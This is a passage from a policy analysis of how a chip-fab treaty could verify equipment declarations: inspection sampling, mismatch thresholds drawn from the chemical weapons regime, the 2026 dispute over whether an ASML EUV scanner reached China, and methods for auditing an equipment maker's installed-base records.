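A 70% chance of finding at least one of the four false entries is a reasonable deterrent. On average, though, the inspectors would find only one, and they would find all four about once in 435 visits. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to check 21 of the 40 tools. If there were 400 tools and still only four false entries, checking 10 would give them less than a 10% chance of finding any.

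If the equipment maker has the right details for all 40 machines, comparing the lists picks out the four false entries. Checking those four would then do more than checking 21 at random. In practice, the maker's out-of-date entries would add some false alarms, but even with five of those, the inspectors could check every doubtful machine and have time for one more.

The equipment maker's list helps even more with tools that the fab left out. Checking a sample of the declared tools can never find an undeclared one. Inspectors can choose machines on the factory floor and look them up in the declaration, but only in rooms they get to see. With the equipment maker's list, they can ask for a particular machine by its serial number.

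Inspectors should still make some random checks. A fab often knows which details its supplier has on file, so it could copy them into its declaration and then change the machine. If inspectors checked the four mismatches and used their other six checks on machines picked at random from the remaining 36, they would have a one-in-six chance of catching a single false entry that appears in both lists. Reading a few more plates takes only minutes once the team is inside.

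### When a mismatch matters

Some tools matter far more than others. The scanner in the earlier invented example can complete 20,000 to 35,000 wafers a year. If each wafer produced 30 working AI dies, one hidden scanner could add between 600,000 and about a million dies a year, as long as the rest of the fab had spare capacity. One missing cleaning tool would add very little. The rules could therefore depend on the type of tool, how many are unexplained and for how long.

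| Type of tool | Unexplained machines that trigger an inspection | Time open |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | 1 | 14 days |
| Immersion scanner | 1 | 75 days |
| Immersion scanner | 2 or more from one operator | 30 days |
| Etch, deposition or coating tool | 2% of the operator's tools of that type | 180 days |
| Other tools | None, but inspectors look for them on their next visit | – |

For EUV scanners and groups of immersion scanners, the checker would have to run several steps at once to meet these deadlines. The numbers are a starting point that the treaty body could adjust after a year or two, when it would know how many mismatches honest fabs normally produce.

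Any threshold gives a cheat room to hide something below it. In one example from the OPCW's guidance, two countries' figures for a Schedule 3 chemical differ by 35 tonnes, and the exporter finds an error that accounts for 20. The remaining 15 tonnes are still unexplained, but they no longer count as a disagreement because they fall below the 30-tonne threshold. In a fab agreement, allowing one unexplained scanner in each 90-day round would add up to four a year. The checker should therefore carry unexplained machines over from one round to the next and count them across all of an operator's sites. It should also follow up a random tenth of the mismatches below the thresholds, so that no operator can be sure a small mismatch will be ignored.

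Supporters of strict rules can point to Syria. Since 2014 the OPCW has raised 26 issues with Syria's chemical weapons declaration and by the end of 2024 had resolved only seven. In 2021 a planned round of talks didn't take place because Syria first failed to answer and then repeatedly refused a visa to one of the OPCW's experts. Without a deadline that leads to consequences, a government can keep a question open for a decade. Strict rules also stop the checker from getting used to mismatches, as those checking chemical shipments seem to have done.

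The case for leniency is that people make a lot of honest mistakes. Treating every outdated address as a possible violation would make it hard to spot the one case that mattered, and might discourage operators from reporting their own errors. Syria amended its chemical weapons declaration 20 times, revealing a production facility, four research sites and work on six chemical agents that it had never declared. Those disclosures were late and incomplete, but if the first correction had been treated harshly, Syria might not have made the rest.

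Under a fab agreement, an operator that reports its own mistake before the checker asks should face no penalty, though repeated corrections for the same type of tool would still be worth a closer look. An operator that misses a deadline should automatically face an inspection, whatever the reason for the delay.

The treaty's secretariat should decide on every step up to and including an inspection, using thresholds published in advance. If another government had to request each inspection, few might happen. In 2024, no country requested a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice inspection of a suspected violation. The unused clarification procedure suggests that governments are reluctant to accuse one another formally. A council shouldn't have to approve inspections either. If both members of the two-country council in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues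 had to agree, each could block inspections of its own fabs.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better voting rule for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against them within 12 hours. Under a similar rule on a two-country council, both countries would have to vote against an inspection to stop it.

The secretariat should decide only what the evidence shows, such as that a scanner with a certain serial number arrived in 2023 and that nobody has accounted for it since. The council should decide whether that is a violation and what to do about it, because those are political decisions. The secretariat should send its findings to every member at the same time, so that the council could not ignore a missing machine without every member government knowing.

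## Whether an equipment maker's record can be believed

An inspector looking for a missing scanner has to trust the equipment maker's record of it. In 2026 senior US officials refused to trust what ASML told them about its own EUV scanners. These machines are few, expensive and constantly maintained by ASML's engineers, so no equipment maker is likely to have better records of any other tool.

### The 2026 dispute

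In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders that one of their EUV scanners might have reached China, where ASML has never had permission to sell one. ASML then circulated a document titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China" among officials in Washington. Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, relays Bloomberg's account of the document. ASML stated that 314 EUV scanners were in use worldwide, another 26 were out of service, and none was in China. ASML also said it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity", and that customers couldn't move a scanner without its help because the machines need special handling.

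Bloomberg made the dispute public on 19 June. The same day, Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that ASML had told Reuters it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any part or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". TechCrunch's *US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview about six weeks before the story broke that the company tracks every machine it has ever shipped.

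Several senior US officials, speaking anonymously, said they believed ASML was not acting in good faith. They claimed to have evidence that it had sent Chinese customers specialised transport equipment and components for use with EUV scanners, but they wouldn't show it, citing its sensitivity. They didn't say they had proof that a complete scanner was running in China. They also complained that ASML had hurried some DUV machines to China before new export rules took effect and had supported a restricted Chinese company, SwaySure.

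The Dutch government could have investigated and chose not to. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in late June to defend Dutch export controls, and on 2 July he told The Economist (*Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*) that his government was not investigating. A member of the Dutch parliament had asked whether the United States had shared any evidence. In his reply of 10 July, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) declined to say in public, and wrote that the authorities act when there is reason to and that there was none at the time.

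According to Volný's Czech article *USA obvinily nejcennější firmu Evropy, že propašovala zakázaný stroj do Číny*, public materials from June 2026 describe no formal US penalty against ASML. Very little has come out since. In late November, Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* still described the affair as a concern raised by the US and denied by the company. By then the two governments were arguing mainly about the MATCH Act.

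### Why ASML's list didn't settle it

ASML had only one of the two lists that a checker needs. The other would come from the few chipmakers that own the scanners, chiefly TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron. If they had given their scanners' serial numbers to a neutral party, a clerk could have compared them with ASML's in an afternoon. Photographing 314 nameplates at an hour each would take one person about eight weeks. Sending a technician to all 340 scanners, at two days each, would take ten people a little over three months. There is no public account of anyone trying either.

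ASML's list was also relevant to only part of the accusation, because it covered whole scanners, while the evidence officials described concerned parts and transport equipment. The Economist found that many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole ASML scanner had gone to China, but some thought related components could have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Even a perfect installed-base record would not show transfers of components.

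ASML and the American officials could both be telling the truth. ASML denied shipping anything "specially designed" for EUV. A part that fits both EUV and DUV machines might not meet that description, but an American official could fairly call it a part for use with EUV scanners. This explanation is a guess, since the officials didn't identify the items. An agreement that covered parts would have to list them by part number.

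Someone could also mistake a Chinese machine for an ASML one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, which had not yet made working chips. Intelligence about EUV parts or equipment in China might concern that project, in which case ASML's record would be correct but would not explain what the Americans had seen. People briefed on Lutnick's claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded", which would fit this explanation and several others.

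ASML couldn't rebut the officials' evidence because they kept it secret. ASML and the scanner's owner could have answered within days if they had been given a serial number or an address. Under an agreement, a government that accuses someone of hiding a machine should have to give the inspectors at least one such detail in confidence, even if it doesn't reveal how it got the information.

Both sides had a stake in the case. ASML wanted to keep selling to China, and parts of the US government wanted tighter controls on ASML's DUV business there. Volný suspects that Washington used the case to push for those controls. Some European officials worry that the Americans want to push ASML into moving business to the United States.

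ASML's strongest argument is physical. An EUV scanner is about the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing (DutchNews.nl, 2026). Stealing one from TSMC and running it in secret would require dozens of people to keep quiet, including engineers who know how to reassemble it. Taking one apart just to copy it would require far less. The 26 retired scanners are the obvious place to look for such copying, because machines that no longer run send no data and need no service visits. ASML says it knows where they all are, but the public accounts leave out whether they are whole, in storage or in pieces.

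### Do the 340 scanners add up?

Outsiders can check the number of EUV scanners on ASML's list against its annual reports, but they cannot check the addresses. The reports give the number of scanners that ASML counted as sold each year, which by its latest figures was 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025.

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
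| EUV scanners sold | 18 | 26 | 31 | 42 | 40 | 53 | 44 | 48 | 302 |

The figures for earlier years are harder to use because many of the first scanners were development models. But ASML shipped its 100th EUV scanner around the end of 2020, and the table lists 75 sales from 2018 to 2020, so about 25 must have come before 2018. That brings the total to roughly 327 by the end of 2025.

ASML's document dates from after the April meeting, so it might include scanners sold in early 2026. ASML's *Transcript investor call Q1 2026* (2026) reports over €4.1 billion of EUV sales for the first quarter. At the average 2024 price, that would be about 21 scanners, but newer models cost more, so 15 to 20 is a better guess. The total at the end of March would then be between 342 and 347.

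ASML's figure of 340 falls between the two totals. Several things could account for the differences.

| Cause | Effect on the public total | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| ASML counted its scanners at the end of 2025, or some weeks later | Either | 15–20 scanners a quarter |
| Scanners shipped but not yet counted as sold | Too low | About 4 at the end of 2023 |
| Early research machines, and any that ASML keeps for itself | Too low, if they are among the 340 | A few |
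| Used scanners that ASML sold a second time | Too high | Probably very few |
| The scanner that SMIC ordered | None | 1 |

The second line comes from ASML's call on its 2023 results, when it valued the EUV scanners it had shipped but not yet counted at €700 million. It had earlier expected €2.3 billion, or about 12 scanners, so this gap can change quickly. SMIC's scanner would have been ASML's first EUV sale to China, but the Dutch government blocked the sale at the last minute in 2019, according to IO+, and the scanner never left the Netherlands. If ASML sold it to another chipmaker, it would appear once, under that buyer.

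The public figures make it very unlikely that ASML left out dozens of scanners, but they can't rule out that it left out a single scanner, which is what the American allegation was about. Even an exact match wouldn't show where the scanners are, because the 340 would still include any scanner that ASML sold to a fab in Taiwan and someone then smuggled to Shanghai.

The number retired, 26, is close to the 25 or so built before 2018. If most of the retired scanners are from those years, a thief would get an outdated design, but one still useful to engineers who have never had a working EUV machine.

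It is also unclear how ASML counted scanners that had not yet been installed. The Economist describes the 340 as all the EUV machines ASML has produced, and the document divides them into scanners in use and scanners out of service. But ASML sells nearly one EUV scanner a week and each takes weeks or months to install, so on any given day several should be in transit or partly assembled. ASML may have counted those as in use or left them out. Fixed status codes and a single reference date would remove the ambiguity, and would have made the sum above easy to finish.

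### What a maker gains by lying

Selling a forbidden EUV scanner would be a bad deal for ASML. At about €190 million, the sale would add about 0.6% to its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, but ASML would risk prosecution at home and the loss of American technology, including the light sources that its subsidiary Cymer develops in the United States.

But equipment makers don't always obey the rules. Volný reports that the United States fined Applied Materials 6.2 billion Czech crowns in 2026 for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment to China. That is between $250 million and $300 million, or a little over two weeks of Applied's service revenue, so it is not a strong deterrent.

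A maker has more reason to be careless than to invent entries. If it suspects that a customer has moved a machine to a forbidden fab, asking about it could lose it sales, and it faces no consequences for staying quiet until somebody finds out. A maker that has already lost track of a machine must either report its own failure or leave the old address in the file. Exempting honest corrections from penalties encourages it to report, because it is then better off admitting the failure than hiding it.

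China accounted for 33% of ASML's system sales in 2025 and 23% in the third quarter of 2026. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+. On 2025 figures, the lost operating income would be nearly €2 billion a year. If a truthful report on Chinese fabs could lead to such a ban, ASML would have a strong reason to keep its answers short. Employees may also have their own reasons, such as a salesman in Shanghai who depends on one chipmaker's orders and doesn't share head office's fear of prosecution in the Netherlands.

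For fabs in the maker's own country, the main danger is that the government, which has power over both the maker and the fab, asks the maker to leave tools out of its record. The maker wouldn't lose a customer by agreeing. ASML is much less exposed to this because it sells almost nothing in Europe, so its records are unusually good evidence about the world's scanners, provided that the Dutch government doesn't want to shield an ally.

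A government could also press its companies to list tools they never delivered. Suppose Washington wanted grounds to inspect a Chinese fab, and an American equipment maker falsely reported delivering ten tools there. The fab would find it very hard to prove that the tools had never existed. China would probably raise this objection to relying on American companies' records, and it could cite the Lutnick affair as an example of an American accusation made without public evidence. Delivery papers signed by the fab would be a good defence against false reports, so an agreement should require the maker to keep them and produce them if the fab denies having a machine.

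### Auditing the record

An auditor can check the equipment maker's list against evidence that other people hold, or that the maker would find hard to alter afterwards.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory serial log | The equipment maker | A machine missing from the list | The maker could change it before the first audit |
| Sales of key parts | Suppliers such as Zeiss | A machine missing from the log too | Spare parts blur the count |
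| Freight and customs papers | Carriers and customs offices | A machine sent somewhere else | No papers for moves inside one country |
| Live test of a connected tool | The fab and the maker | An entry for a machine that isn't there | Doesn't work for retired or disconnected tools |

The maker gives each machine a serial number while building it, and the number then appears in test results, purchase orders and the shipping file. The auditor would look for gaps in the sequence and ask what happened to each missing number. To pass the audit, a false log would have to agree with the records of several departments. After the first audit, the maker could give the treaty body a hash of the log every quarter, so that nobody could rewrite old entries undetected.

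The parts count is a better test because it relies on an outside company. The German firm Zeiss makes the projection mirrors for every EUV scanner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has delivered 372 sets. ASML says that 340 went into finished scanners, 10 are in scanners on the factory floor, 18 were replacements and 4 are in the warehouse. If the auditor finds only 3 in the warehouse, one set is missing. It may have gone into an unlisted scanner, or someone may have sold it separately, which a list of machines would not reveal. Zeiss would have to supply serial numbers, because if it gave only totals, ASML could hide the missing set by counting it as a replacement.

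Zeiss is not wholly independent either, because ASML owns nearly a quarter of its chip optics business. An auditor could also check against a count of lasers. kdwalmsley writes in *Chip Wars Update* that ASML developed its EUV light source with Cymer and the German laser maker Trumpf. ASML now owns Cymer, so the auditor should get that count from Trumpf.

Freight papers are useful because several parties would each have some record of an EUV scanner's move, including the airline, the insurer and two customs offices. The scanner weighs more than one large cargo plane can carry, so it travels in parts, in special containers. Outsiders already check equipment makers this way on a small scale. In October 2025 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) sent ASML details of five shipments from 2024 to Chinese customers that it believed had ties to the defence industry, and asked whether ASML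 had delivered the goods, what they were and whether it had had export licences. A treaty auditor could ask the same questions about any shipment, with a legal right to the answers.

The maker's record, the invoice and the customs form will often name the wrong user even when the maker has not lied. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* describes Chinese companies hiding their identities to get around US restrictions. All three documents can name the same buyer when that buyer is only a front, so the auditor should trace some of the machines to the buildings where they are kept.

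The auditor could run a live test by picking a scanner at random and having an observer in the fab run a harmless command on it at a time chosen that morning. If ASML's screen in the Netherlands shows the command with the right serial number a moment later, the scanner is probably where ASML says it is. The observer would also have to read the nameplate, because software can report a false serial number.

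The number of checks needed depends on what the auditor is looking for. If one entry were false, checking 30 of the 314 scanners in use would find it less than 10% of the time. If ten were false, about 80 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A random sample is therefore a good way to find out whether a maker's records are generally sloppy, but answering an accusation like Lutnick's requires checking every scanner. There are few enough EUV scanners to do that.

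The Dutch government could run most of this audit under its own laws, but others may not believe the results. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European export controls were effective and had no loopholes (dpa-AFX, *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster*, 2026). American officials who distrust ASML are unlikely to accept an assurance from the governments defending it. A joint team of one Dutch, one American and one Chinese auditor would be slower and argue more, but its findings would be much harder to dismiss.

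### From EUV scanners to everything else

Most of this audit would work for immersion scanners too. ASML makes nearly all of them, Zeiss supplies the lenses, and every one has a serial number. But there are more of them than EUV scanners. ASML sold 385 from 2023 to 2025 alone, more than all the EUV scanners it has ever built.

*Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* (2026) attributes the estimate of 343 machines in China to CTS, a Washington think tank, which counted only ASML's immersion scanners. Of these, 270 are the NXT:1980i and 28 are the more advanced NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i. CTS puts China's purchases at about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025. Adding the earlier estimates for 2022 and 2023 gives roughly 250 to 270 over four years, which leaves 75 to 90 from before 2022 or from resale. That remainder is believable for a country that had been buying scanners for decades.

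ASML has not published a claim about immersion scanners like the one it made about EUV, and it would have trouble supporting one. CTS points to a second-hand market in the NXT:1980Di, so some scanners are resold without ASML's involvement. An auditor could probably confirm the number of immersion scanners ASML has built to within a few machines, but would have to visit many fabs to confirm where they are.

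Etch and deposition tools need a different kind of audit. Tokyo Electron ships 4,000 to 6,000 machines a year, so in a typical month it ships about as many machines as the total number of EUV machines ASML has ever built. Parts purchases would be a very loose check on how many tools a company made, because no single supplier makes a part that limits how many etch tools can be built, and many parts are bought to replace worn ones.

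Sampling works better when a maker has sold many tools. Suppose Tokyo Electron lists 20,000 etch tools, and inspectors read the nameplates of 150 chosen at random. If all 150 entries are right, the inspectors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the entries on the list are wrong. But 2% is 400 tools, which could equip a large fab. Inspectors should therefore take separate samples for each country and each large chipmaker, and check more of the machines that went to buyers with advanced fabs.

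To find etch tools that the maker left off its list, the auditor would have to rely on the factory's serial log and on machines that inspectors happen to find in fabs. The maker could leave out a few hundred without anyone noticing. But those tools would be of little use for making advanced chips without scanners, so the audit should spend most of its money on ASML's list.
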